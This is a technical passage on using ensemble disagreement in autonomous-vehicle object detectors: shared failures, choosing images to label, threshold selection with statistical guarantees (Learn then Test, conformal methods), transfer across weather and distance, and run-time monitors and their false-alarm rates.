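At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to 19, and the mean and spread of their outputs were both near zero. The mean passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres, which is less than the stopping distance of about 19 metres. Vassilev and colleagues call it a systemic failure when a sign is present but the mean is low and the spread is small. They could recognise the failure because they knew where the sign was; the detectors would have produced the same mean and spread on an empty road.

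| Mean | Spread | What it can mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | The members agree that the object exists. They are usually right but may share a false detection. | A random sample of such detections against labels |
| High | Large | Most members are confident, while one misses the object or scores it low. The members' score scales may also differ. | Whether the same member deviates on clear images |
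| Low | Large | Some members find a real object that others miss, or one or two report an object that does not exist. | The images themselves |
| Low | Small | There is no object, or every member misses it. If the scores are middling, the members may agree that the image is ambiguous. | Labels, a map or another sensor |

Whether a spread is large depends on the mean. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 for a mean of 0.5, 0.30 for 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.02. The spread therefore has to shrink when the car approaches the sign and all scores rise towards 1, and when all detectors lose the sign and their scores fall towards 0. Developers should compare the spreads of scenarios with similar means.

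The spread can also narrow while detection gets worse. With the altered sign on a clear day, the mean was about 0.65 between 43.55 and 34.55 metres, with a large spread. At 31.55 metres, most of the detectors had lost the sign. The mean had dropped to about 0.15 and the spread had narrowed, which an engineer who watched only the spread would have taken for an improvement.

### Drawing the limits of the ODD

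The stopping-distance formula also converts a detection distance into a speed limit. If the detectors find a partly hidden sign only at 13 metres, a car with a reaction time of one second can stop in time on dry asphalt at speeds up to about 30 km/h. On wet asphalt, where the study assumes a friction of 0.25, the limit is about 21 km/h. Developers can therefore keep a difficult condition in the ODD by limiting the car's speed in that condition. Because ambulances can park on any street, this is more realistic than excluding parked ambulances from the ODD.

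The published results for rain are too lenient to support such a limit, because Vassilev and colleagues use the dry stopping distance of 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario, including the heaviest rain. Their own formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, so a scenario that passes at 26 metres in the rain would leave the car about half the distance it needs to stop.

They also concede that the study covers one object class, that CARLA's weather is simplified, and that its images lack the motion blur of a real camera at speed. Because the detectors never trained on simulator images, some of their weakness in simulated fog may come from the way CARLA draws fog. The detectors did pass the clear scenario with an unobstructed sign, so they can cope with the simulator's images in general. The road tests showed the same kinds of failure, but there were only two, and neither involved fog or rain.

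The evidence for the spread is weaker. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, and their pass criterion uses only the mean. They cite the wide spread in the failed scenarios as a sign of trouble, but the failure was already clear from the low mean. They did not test whether the spread predicts errors that the mean does not. Their data would allow one to check whether, among scenarios with the same mean at 40 metres, those with a larger spread fail more often at 25.55 metres.

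They also present selected cases rather than the failure rate for each condition, and a developer would need those rates to draw a boundary. Even counting every failure over the whole grid would not give the failure rate on real roads, because the grid weights foggy nights and clear afternoons equally, regardless of how often each occurs.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as conditions are added. A sixth weather condition with three levels would increase the first set from 972 scenarios to 2,916. Vassilev and colleagues suggest random sampling, or a search guided by scenarios in which the detectors' output is highly sensitive. If developers measure sensitivity by the spread, that search will lead them away from scenarios in which all detectors miss the sign. The search should therefore also look for known objects at which the detectors' mean output is low.

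Developers can find weak conditions in a simulator without using the spread, because the simulator records where every object is. In *Simulation-based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, Patel and Jung (2025) simulated a motorway scene in 21 combinations of weather and time of day. They scored ready-made laser-scanner detectors by average precision and recall, the share of real objects found. Recall also accounts for objects that all ensemble members miss. However, the 547 frames give only about 26 per condition, and neighbouring frames are similar, so small differences between conditions would mean little. The spread is more useful on real recordings, where nobody has labelled the objects.

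### Choosing images to label by spread

A test fleet records far more images than people can label. In active learning, the current model helps to choose which images they label next. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe how the chip maker NVIDIA did this with an ensemble:

1. Train several detectors on the images labelled so far.
2. Run them on the unlabelled images and compute the mutual information for each class at each position in the image.
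3. Take the highest value as the image's score.
4. Send the images with the highest scores to annotators, add them to the training set and retrain.

The maximum suits this purpose because an average over the image would favour crowded scenes over a single puzzling object. However, it is sensitive to outliers because one position determines the score. Successive video frames also get similar scores, so annotators may label the same cyclist dozens of times. Haussmann and colleagues therefore also tried choosing images that differ from each other. When they selected 10,000 images, accuracy (mean average precision, weighted over object sizes) was 69.7% with random choice, 70.4% with the highest scores alone and up to 71.3% with scores and diversity combined.

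A larger experiment started with 100,000 labelled images and added 200,000. Accuracy was 73.4% when the added images were chosen at random, 75.3% when they were chosen by the mutual information of six detectors, and 75.2% when they were chosen by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which requires no ensemble. The images chosen by mutual information contained fewer objects to label than those chosen by entropy, 4.8 million compared with 5.3 million. Randomly chosen images contained only 3.7 million, so part of the gain over random choice may come from having more labels. *SELECT* (2025), a method for labelling laser scans, accounts for labelling effort by dividing the expected contribution of each query by the number of new labels it requires.

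Haussmann and colleagues then compared an ensemble with human experts at selecting images to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. The ensemble's eight detectors scored two million night images and selected 19,000, and the experts chose the same number by hand. The table shows how much each selection improved accuracy over the original detector, in percent.

| Training images chosen by | Test images | Bicycle | Person | Car |
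|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | All | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble | All | 5.94 | 3.28 | 1.07 |
| Experts | Expert-chosen only | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | Expert-chosen only | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.28 |

The full test set combined images that the ensemble had selected as difficult with images that the experts had selected, which partly explains the ensemble's large lead on it. On the experts' images alone, the ensemble's advantage is modest for bicycles and negligible for people. A random sample of night images would have been a fairer test than either set. Still, the ensemble did at least about as well as the experts on the two classes it was meant to improve, and it didn't require experts to search for images.

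### Rare objects and hard objects

An ensemble's spread can be large even for objects where more labels would not help. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at Waymo trained five laser-scanner detectors from different random initial weights and ranked objects by the variance of the five scores, counting a miss as zero. The variance was high both for rare objects, such as unusually shaped lorries, and for ordinary cars that were far away or mostly hidden. More training data can help with the rare lorries, but a distant car that returns only a few laser points stays ambiguous however many similar cars people label.

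They therefore excluded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had 200 or fewer laser points. Each method then selected 1,268 objects, and annotators labelled each object in every frame where it appeared. Vehicles over 7 metres long served as an example of rare objects.

| Selection | Share of large vehicles | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.60% | 0.873 |
| Largest variance | 13.72% | 0.869 |
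| Largest variance, hard objects excluded | 24.61% | 0.886 |

Choosing by variance alone found five times as many large vehicles as random choice, but the retrained detector was no better overall. Adding the filter improved it. However, the filter prevents the method from selecting any object that stays beyond 50 metres, although annotators do label a selected object in its distant frames. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour on wet asphalt needs slightly more than 50 metres to stop, so developers should examine objects that stay beyond that distance separately.

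*HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) also uses distance and the number of laser points, but includes them in its uncertainty score. On the KITTI driving data, a detector trained on 24% of the samples matched the accuracy of one trained on all of them.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty have been less useful for selecting camera images. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods on KITTI and BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. Plain entropy worked better than epistemic uncertainty estimated from ten dropout passes. Favouring images with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty did not help either, which seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that their validation images also contain ambiguous objects,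 so training without such objects does not help.

The poor result may have more to do with dropout than with epistemic uncertainty. In the tests by Haussmann and colleagues, mutual information from dropout did worse than random choice (72.0% against 73.4%), but mutual information from separately trained detectors did better. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues gained most from calibrating the uncertainties and giving rare classes more weight, which together raised mean average precision by 1.5 to 2 points over plain entropy.

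They also found that the ranking of the methods depended on the test images. When they ranked five methods on 100 random parts of the validation set, some rankings matched the full-set ranking and others reversed it completely. A lead of one point on a single validation set is therefore weak evidence for a selection method. Developers should compare methods on images that match their ODD.

### When different data are needed

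Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not necessarily identify the best images to label. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used collections of images that several people had labelled to estimate the regret, which is how much worse a network does on an image than the best possible predictor would. On a group of collections that included plankton and tree species, labelling the images with the highest regret worked about as well as random choice or worse. Using the entropy of the same network's predictions generally led to a better choice of images.

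The value of a label depends on how it changes the retrained network's errors on all inputs. A network can be badly wrong about an image so unusual that its label helps with almost nothing else. Such a label may still be worth adding for safety if the object is a child in a costume, because average accuracy gives little weight to rare but serious errors. Paplhám and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a method identified regret and how well it selected images. Developers who use the spread both to raise an alarm and to choose data should test the two uses separately.

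An alternative is to estimate directly how much each kind of data would help. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for a network that plans a car's path from sensor data. They grouped ten-second driving clips by city and trained the network on small additional amounts from each group. They then fitted a curve, a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), to each group's results to predict the improvement from n more clips. Here a is the largest improvement the group can bring, and τ determines how soon the gains level off. The method repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain.

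Suppose that clips from one city can add at most 2 points, with τ = 200, and clips from another can add at most 4 points, with τ = 2,000. The first clip adds about 0.010 points in the first city and 0.002 in the second, so the method starts with the first city. After about 320 clips, the gain per clip there has also fallen to 0.002, and the method starts choosing clips from the second city too. A ranking by uncertainty has no such stopping point and may keep choosing clips from a group that can add little more.

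Dimlioglu and colleagues' method matched or beat random selection, selection for diversity and selection by a single network's entropy, with up to about 80% less additional data. They did not compare it with ensemble spread, and a planner may respond to new data differently from a detector. The method also assumes that each group helps independently of the others, and developers have to run the trial trainings.

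None of these methods can select images of a condition that the fleet has never recorded. If all recordings come from summer, the images with the largest spread are also summer images, and labelling them does little to improve the detector in snow. Developers therefore have to check the recordings against each condition in the ODD and send cars out to record any that are missing.

Selecting images by spread misses errors that ensemble members share, so developers can reserve part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen images. If one image in 500 contains a particular shared error, a random sample of 1,500 images has a 95% probability of including at least one such image.

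For a condition already in the recordings, developers can check whether more data from it will help. They label one batch, retrain the ensemble and measure errors and spread on separate drives in that condition. If the errors fall, another batch is probably worthwhile. If only the spread falls, the ensemble members now agree more on their mistakes. If neither changes, developers should look at the images. If a person can easily recognise the object, the detector may need more varied examples or a different design. If a person cannot recognise it either, the better remedy is another sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD.

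## Setting a threshold and testing it under new conditions

Once developers know where a detector is weak, they still have to choose the uncertainty threshold. If a detection's uncertainty indicator is above this threshold, the software rejects the detection instead of passing it to the motion planner.

### The trade between false reports and withheld objects

The table applies four thresholds to the ten detections from the previous test example, three of which were wrong.

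| Threshold on the spread | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 30% | 7 of 7 |
| 0.20 | 7 | 14% | 6 of 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 33% | 2 of 7 |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0% | 1 of 7 |

Retention is the last column expressed as a percentage. Only the lowest threshold removes every wrong detection, but it also withholds six real objects. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 even raises the proportion of wrong detections, because the shared error I remains.

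A performance target sets a limit, α, on accepted detections that are wrong. Patel and Jung apply this limit to the per-frame share described earlier, averaged over frames, which they call the false acceptance proportion. Suppose one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong. A second frame has one, which is wrong, and a third has no accepted detections. The shares are 0.1, 1 and 0, so the proportion is 37%, although only 2 of the 11 accepted detections (18%) are wrong.

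A simple way to choose a threshold is to take the highest one that keeps the error rate within the limit on labelled data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method on simulated data with 200 labelled examples and a limit of 5%. On new data from the same source, the error rate exceeded the limit in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Picking the highest threshold that passes favours those that passed by luck. Rules with a statistical guarantee kept the error rate within the limit in every trial, but they accepted far fewer inputs. Where 10% of all outputs were errors, the best of these rules accepted 0.8% of inputs on average, compared with 85% for the simple method.

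### Selecting a threshold with a guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For the false acceptance proportion, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before looking at the selection data, fix the limit α, an error probability δ and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of wrong detections in each of n frames, and average these shares to get R.
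3. Compute a p-value, which is small if such a low average would be unlikely with a true proportion above α.
4. Go through the candidates from the lowest threshold upwards. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true proportion at the chosen threshold is then at most α. The procedure needs no correction for testing many candidates, because it can choose a threshold whose true proportion exceeds α only if the first such candidate in the list passes. This happens with probability at most δ, and if that candidate fails, the search ends. Testing 100 candidates in any order would require correcting for their number by dividing δ by 100. The order must not depend on the selection data. Starting with the lowest threshold makes sense because it accepts so little that the proportion is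 usually small.

Patel and Jung use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two numbers:

exp(−n·h) and e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉)

Here h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)), r is the smaller of R and α, e is Euler's number, and Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent trials, each with error probability α. Suppose α and δ are both 5% and there are 1,000 frames. A measured proportion of 3% gives a p-value of about 0.003 and passes. A proportion of 4% gives a p-value of about 0.22 and fails, even though 4% is below the 5% limit. The highest proportion that passes is about 3.5%.

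The procedure assumes that the n units are independent draws from one distribution and that the vehicle will encounter the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the detector or the distribution's shape. The guarantee holds only on average over that distribution, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues warn, all the errors may fall into one group of inputs, such as a single object class or lighting condition.

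### The least number of error-free units

Even a perfect result proves little if there are few data. Suppose the true proportion is just above α. The excess is hardest to notice if all the errors are concentrated in a few units, so that a fraction α of the units contains only wrong detections and the rest contain none. The probability that n independent units are all free of errors is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. To reject this possibility at error probability δ, developers need (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

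n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For δ = 0.05, this is 59 units when α = 0.05 and 299 when α = 0.01, or approximately 3/α. Patel and Jung test each selected threshold again on separate data with an error probability of δ/2, which takes slightly more units.

| Limit α | Units to select a threshold (δ = 0.05) | Units to test it (δ/2 = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 368 |
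| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These minimums assume that the data contain no accepted wrong detections. If one unit consists entirely of errors, an exact binomial test at α = 0.01 needs 473 units instead of 299. A poorly chosen test also requires more data. Zhou and Wang calculate that, for a limit of 5% with a strict correction for 200 candidates, the exact binomial bound needs 149 error-free examples, while the simpler Hoeffding bound needs 1,520.

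### Why neighbouring frames are not separate evidence

In nuScenes, labelled frames are half a second apart, so 299 of them cover two and a half minutes of driving. Successive frames are so similar that an error-free frame adds little evidence to the one before it, and a mistake repeated in 40 successive frames counts for little more than one mistake. Splitting frames at random between threshold selection and testing also puts near-copies of the selection frames into the test set.

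*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows how to adapt some statistical guarantees to grouped or repeated observations. A simpler remedy is to treat each recorded sequence as one unit and use the average share over its frames. This discards differences between frames, so it can understate the evidence. It can still overstate the evidence, because several nuScenes sequences may come from the same drive.

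At α = 0.01, selecting and testing a threshold takes at least 667 independent sequences in each condition. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of recording, but the sequences have to come from different places and days. If only 16% of recorded sequences are rainy, as in the nuScenes validation set, developers would need about 4,200 sequences to get 667 in rain, so it is more practical to send cars out when it rains.

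### Moving a threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold selected in one condition still meets its limit in another. They trained four networks with different seeds on KITTI and another four on nuScenes, all using PointPillars, a common design for laser-scanner data. They selected separate thresholds for the spatial indicator, which measures how little the members' boxes overlap, and the existence indicator, which rises as the members' average confidence falls.

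They moved thresholds in both directions between three kinds of conditions:

- near and far, divided at the median distance of the detections (about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes)
- clear weather and rain, using 4,449 clear and 968 rainy daytime frames from nuScenes
- KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector.

The sensor, country, traffic and networks all differ in the last comparison, so Patel and Jung use it as a control.

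After moving a threshold to a new condition, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion on separate data from that condition. The target is "applicable" in that condition if the whole interval is at or below the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" otherwise. If even the lowest candidate threshold fails in the original condition, there is no threshold to move.

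They fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% as performance targets before computing any outcome. They added 5% and 10% as exploratory limits to see where the test would reach a decision. They also repeated the analysis with five random divisions of the data, which all reuse the same recordings, so agreement among them is not five independent confirmations.

### Outcomes by sequence and by frame

The data contained too few sequences to establish any of the three performance targets. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, but selecting a threshold at a limit of 1% alone requires 299. The division left 68 sequences for selection and 67 for testing, which is enough for a limit of 10% but not 5%. Rain had only 9 to 12 sequences in each part and KITTI had about 20 drives, too few even for 10%. Of the 240 outcomes at the limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, only five were decisive, all of them "applicable"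 on nuScenes at 10%.

Counted in frames, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decisive. The threshold for the spatial indicator broke the 1% limit in all five divisions when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, and in one of five when moved from near to far in KITTI. The threshold for the existence indicator broke it in three of five when moved from far to near in nuScenes. No move between clear weather and rain broke the limit, but this is weak evidence for the spatial indicator, because no threshold for it passed the selection in rain and one passed in only two divisions in clear weather.

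Thresholds set at near distance and applied at far distance, or set in clear weather and applied in rain, broke the 10% limit for at least one indicator in four or five of the five divisions. Thresholds applied in the reverse direction always met it.

These results overstate the evidence because the frames are not independent. Patel and Jung therefore ran a check that kept each sequence whole when they divided the data, though they still counted frames. Every move that had broken its limit in at least four divisions did so again, so near-copies in the test data do not explain the failures. But some of the "wrong" detections in KITTI may be real cars without a label. One threshold let through 1,536 wrong detections that lay inside the camera image and barely overlapped any labelled car or other object, and nobody checked how many of these were cars.

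Thresholds that met the 1% limit after being moved to a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The limit caused more of this loss than the move did, since thresholds selected in the new condition itself kept a median of at most 33%. With these indicators and detectors, meeting a 1% limit means rejecting most correct detections in any condition. For the existence indicator, every threshold selected at 1% was below 0.25, so it accepted only cars that all four ensemble members had found.

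### Why AUROC did not reveal the failure in rain

The table compares the condition in which Patel and Jung selected the threshold with the one to which they moved it.

| Move | Indicator | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
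| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

At far distance, the indicator separated wrong from correct detections less well, as measured by AUROC, and there were more wrong detections. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar decline for image classifiers. As the images became more distorted, rejecting uncertain outputs helped less compared with using a perfect ranking.

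In rain, AUROC did not fall, and the threshold rejected nearly the same share of wrong detections, and of correct ones, as in clear weather. But a larger share of all detections was wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 20% of the wrong detections and 80% of the correct ones. If 33% of all detections are wrong, 11% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42% are wrong, that figure rises to 15%. AUROC does not reflect this increase because it depends on how well the indicator ranks wrong detections against correct ones, not on how many there are of each.

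A change in how errors were distributed over frames added to the effect. With the threshold selected for a 10% limit, the share of wrong detections among all accepted ones rose from 12% to 17%, while the average share per frame rose from 9% to 17%. More of the errors must have been in frames with few accepted detections, where each error raises the per-frame average more. Patel and Jung do not attribute these changes to rain itself, since the rainy frames come from only 24 sequences and also differ in location and traffic.

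The scale of the spatial indicator differed between the datasets. Its median for correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. The nuScenes threshold was therefore too lenient for the KITTI detector and let through about 25% of its wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A developer who looked only at the AUROC, which was much better on KITTI, would have expected the threshold to work well. The scale of the existence indicator also shifted in the cases where a threshold set at far range failed at near range.

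### What the target leaves out

A frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors. If a threshold is so low that only one frame in 200 contains an accepted detection, the false acceptance proportion cannot exceed 0.5%, even if all those detections are wrong. When Patel and Jung moved the spatial threshold from KITTI to nuScenes, it formally met the target for this reason, but retention was close to zero. They therefore report retention with every "applicable" outcome.

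Retention also leaves out some cars, because it counts only correct detections that passed the three-of-four vote. These covered 86% of the labelled cars in KITTI and 40% in nuScenes. If those percentages held in every condition, a retention of 29% would mean that about 25% of the cars in KITTI and 12% in nuScenes reach the planner. The software also builds each detection around a box from the first member, so it loses any car that this member misses, even if the other three find it. A car that no member detects affects neither the false acceptance proportion nor the retention.

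A system therefore needs a second target that limits missed objects, measured against all labelled objects. Learn then Test can handle several limits at once if each candidate must pass a test for every limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an object detector on everyday photographs, using 3,000 labelled images to control the share of objects found, the accuracy of their outlines and the correctness of their classes. Adding limits makes it more likely that no candidate passes.

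*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies such a combination for question-answering systems. The method must keep the error rate of the answers below α and answer at least a minimum share of the questions. If it cannot guarantee both, it selects no threshold. This happened in a test with questions from a different collection. For a detector, having no threshold would be more useful than having one that meets its error limit by discarding nearly every car.

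### A threshold for each condition

If a threshold fails in a condition such as rain, developers can set another one for that condition, but the vehicle must then recognise the condition while driving. It can estimate distance from an object's bounding box, but for rain it needs a separate signal, whose errors also count towards the risk. Each condition also needs its own data. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often a detector misperceived a car ahead in KITTI. In ordinary scenes, the measured rate was 5.2% over 1,479 frames, with a 99% upper confidence bound of 6.7%. In crowded scenes, the measured rate was lower, at 4.5%, but there were only 67 frames, so the upper bound was 11.0%. Both bounds treat frames as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

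In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) use a Bayesian model to estimate the failure rate in each situation. Applied to a camera detector on BDD100K, the model revealed situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single overall estimate did not show. Such a model can estimate the failure rate even for a situation with few recordings, but that estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

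Another option is to use a single threshold that passes the selection in every condition, with δ divided by the number of conditions. The vehicle then doesn't need to recognise the condition. With near and far distance as the conditions, Patel and Jung never found that such a threshold exceeded its limit, but it kept fewer correct detections at near distance than one selected for near distance alone.

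Guarding against new conditions can mean rejecting almost all inputs. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of data, selected thresholds on three of them and tested on the other three. A rule based on the exact binomial bound exceeded the 10% limit in 27% of trials, compared with none when all six groups were used for both selection and testing. Setting a threshold for each of the three selection groups and using the strictest reduced this to 1%, but the share of accepted inputs fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had few examples, and the hardest group determined the threshold. The strictest threshold also has no guarantee for a group harder than all those tested.

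In the test on AI-generated images, a few hard image generators caused the failures. A threshold set for a 20% limit never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. Developers should therefore look for the hardest condition in their ODD before they rely on a threshold chosen on a mixture of conditions.

### Reweighting the selection data

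If the conditions in operation are the same as those in the recordings, only in different proportions, developers can weight the recorded frames to match. Suppose 5% of the selection frames are rainy but 20% of the frames in operation will be. Each rainy frame then gets a weight of 4, and each clear one a weight of 0.84. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this approach for prediction intervals, and Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, extended it to Learn then Test. Weighting makes the result depend more on the few rainy frames, which weakens the evidence. By a standard formula, 1,000 independent frames weighted in this way provide about as much evidence as 680 unweighted ones.

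The method assumes that the same input leads to the same error rate in both settings. It also requires the selection data to include every kind of input that occurs in operation, because weighting the recorded inputs cannot make up for missing conditions such as snow.

Weights are hard to estimate for images because developers rarely know how much more or less likely a particular image is in operation than in the recordings. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* that estimating this ratio can be prohibitively difficult. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that cutting off very large weights makes the estimate more stable but generally biased, and that any guarantee has to account for errors in the estimated weights. Weighting by a few known conditions, such as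 rain or distance, is more realistic, provided the recordings within each condition resemble those in operation.

### Conformal intervals and thresholds

The software can pass on an uncertain detection with a margin instead of rejecting it. Conformal prediction calculates how large the margin has to be. Developers take n objects with labelled distances, say 99, divide the absolute error in each distance estimate by the ensemble's spread for that object, and sort the results. For 90% coverage, they take the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), here the 90th smallest, and multiply it by the spread for each new object. If the value is 4, a car with a spread of 0.24 metres gets a margin of 0.96 metres on either side, and one with a spread of 0.5 metres gets 2 metres. The interval contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new object and the labelled ones are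 exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but frames from one drive generally are not.

The correction can be large. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) took intervals for box edges directly from an ensemble of five detectors. With a target of 90%, these intervals contained the true box in only 21% of cases. Conformal intervals of fixed width around a single detector of the same type achieved 88%, but they averaged 55 pixels wide, compared with 12 for the ensemble's intervals. Scaling the conformal intervals by the ensemble's spread made coverage more even between small and large objects but widened the intervals slightly.

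A margin based on the spread can be too small when the members share an error. If all members place a car 3 metres too close and differ by only a centimetre, its margin in the example above is 4 centimetres. The 90% guarantee can still hold because it is an average across cars, and other cars have wider margins than they need. As Timans and colleagues point out, the guarantee also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses.

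Intervals can also be scaled without an ensemble. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) scale them by the aleatoric uncertainty that a single detector predicts. They argue that this better reflects how difficult an individual object is, since epistemic uncertainty diminishes as the model improves. On three driving data sets, including a test on data from a different source, the scaled intervals were tighter than fixed ones without losing coverage.

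Conformal methods can also set a detector's thresholds. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first choose a confidence threshold, then a margin for the boxes and a set of possible classes for each object. They build on conformal risk control, which applies to an error measure between 0 and 1 and requires the sum of the n measured errors, plus 1 for the worst possible next case, to be at most α(n + 1). For α = 0.01, 99 error-free units are enough, compared with 299 for Learn then Test.

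The smaller number comes with a weaker guarantee, which limits the error averaged over all the selection data sets that developers might have collected. The threshold chosen from one unlucky data set may therefore have an error above α. Learn then Test limits the probability of choosing such a threshold to δ. The basic conformal method also requires that the error never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of missed objects meets this requirement because lowering the confidence threshold never loses a detection, but the share of accepted detections that are wrong does not, as the example with ten detections showed.

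None of these guarantees automatically holds under a new condition. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, propose generating synthetic data for the new condition. The vehicle measures a quantity that describes its situation, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces data for that value, and the software uses them to recalculate its safety margins. They tested this for motion planning in a simulator. For a detector in rain, the margins would be reliable only to the extent that the synthetic rain resembled real rain, and developers would need labelled recordings of real rain to check that.

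## Using the spread in operation and in a safety case

After choosing a threshold, developers have to decide what the vehicle does when the spread exceeds it, and show that this reaction makes the vehicle safer. Software called a run-time monitor compares the spread with the threshold during driving. Developers justify its use in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe.

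### The monitor step by step

For each camera frame, the vehicle's software does the following:

1. It runs all ensemble members on the frame.
2. It groups their boxes by object and computes each object's spread.
3. It matches each object with the previous frame and smooths the spread over time.
4. It compares the smoothed value with the uncertainty threshold.
5. If the value is above the threshold, it slows the car down, relies on another sensor or asks the driver to take over.

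Smoothing prevents a single odd frame from triggering the brakes. A simple method stores one value per object and moves it, say, 30% of the way towards the new spread in every frame. Suppose the threshold is 0.20, and the spread of a pedestrian's scores jumps from 0.05 to 0.30 and stays there. The smoothed value rises to 0.13, 0.18 and 0.21, so the alarm goes off in the third frame. At 10 frames per second, this is 0.2 seconds later than without smoothing, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers 2.7 metres in that time.

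Running the ensemble uses up part of the one-second reaction time in the stopping-distance formula, which also has to cover planning and applying the brakes. If one detector takes 30 milliseconds per frame, five in succession take 150, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds. The developers then have to run the members in parallel or use a kind of ensemble that needs less computation. Handing over to the driver takes much longer. If the driver needs five seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in that time, so it has to brake for a closer object before it hands over.

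The reaction can depend on how high the uncertainty is. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes several uncertainty thresholds for a network that labels every pixel. Crossing successive thresholds notifies the system, slows the vehicle and finally moves it to a safe state. The monitor uses dropout rather than an ensemble. For each pixel, it counts how often each class scores highest in five passes and converts the counts into a value between 0 and 1, then averages these values over the image. A pixel's value is 0 when all five passes agree, 0.35 when one predicts a different class, and only 0.45 when two predict the same different class. Because it averages over the whole image, this monitor is better suited to detecting changes such as nightfall or snow than uncertainty about a single pedestrian.

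To save computation, Vogt and colleagues also tried running one pass per frame and taking the spread over a sliding window of frames. The scene changes between frames, which adds to the apparent uncertainty, so the window has to be shorter when the car is moving faster or the camera's frame rate is lower.

For a doubtful pedestrian, slowing down is usually better than rejecting the detection, because it costs only a little time if nobody is there.

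### How often the alarm goes off

At 10 frames per second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm in 0.1% of frames therefore means 36 false alarms an hour. If the 0.1% applies to each object and a typical frame contains ten objects, there could be up to 360 an hour.

One false alarm in ten hours requires a rate of 1 in 360,000 frames. To show this with 95% confidence, developers need about 30 hours of representative driving without a false alarm, assuming that false alarms are independent.

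Requiring a large spread in three successive frames reduces false alarms much less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames, the false-alarm probability would fall from 0.001 to 0.001³, which gives about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. But a reflection or a strange billboard that causes a large spread is usually still visible a tenth of a second later. If 80% of false-alarm frames are followed by another, the 36 false-alarm frames per hour form about 7 episodes with an average length of five frames. Of these episodes, 64% last at least three frames, so about 4.6 false alarms an hour remain. Developers should therefore count episodes in continuous recordings instead of multiplying the rates for single frames.

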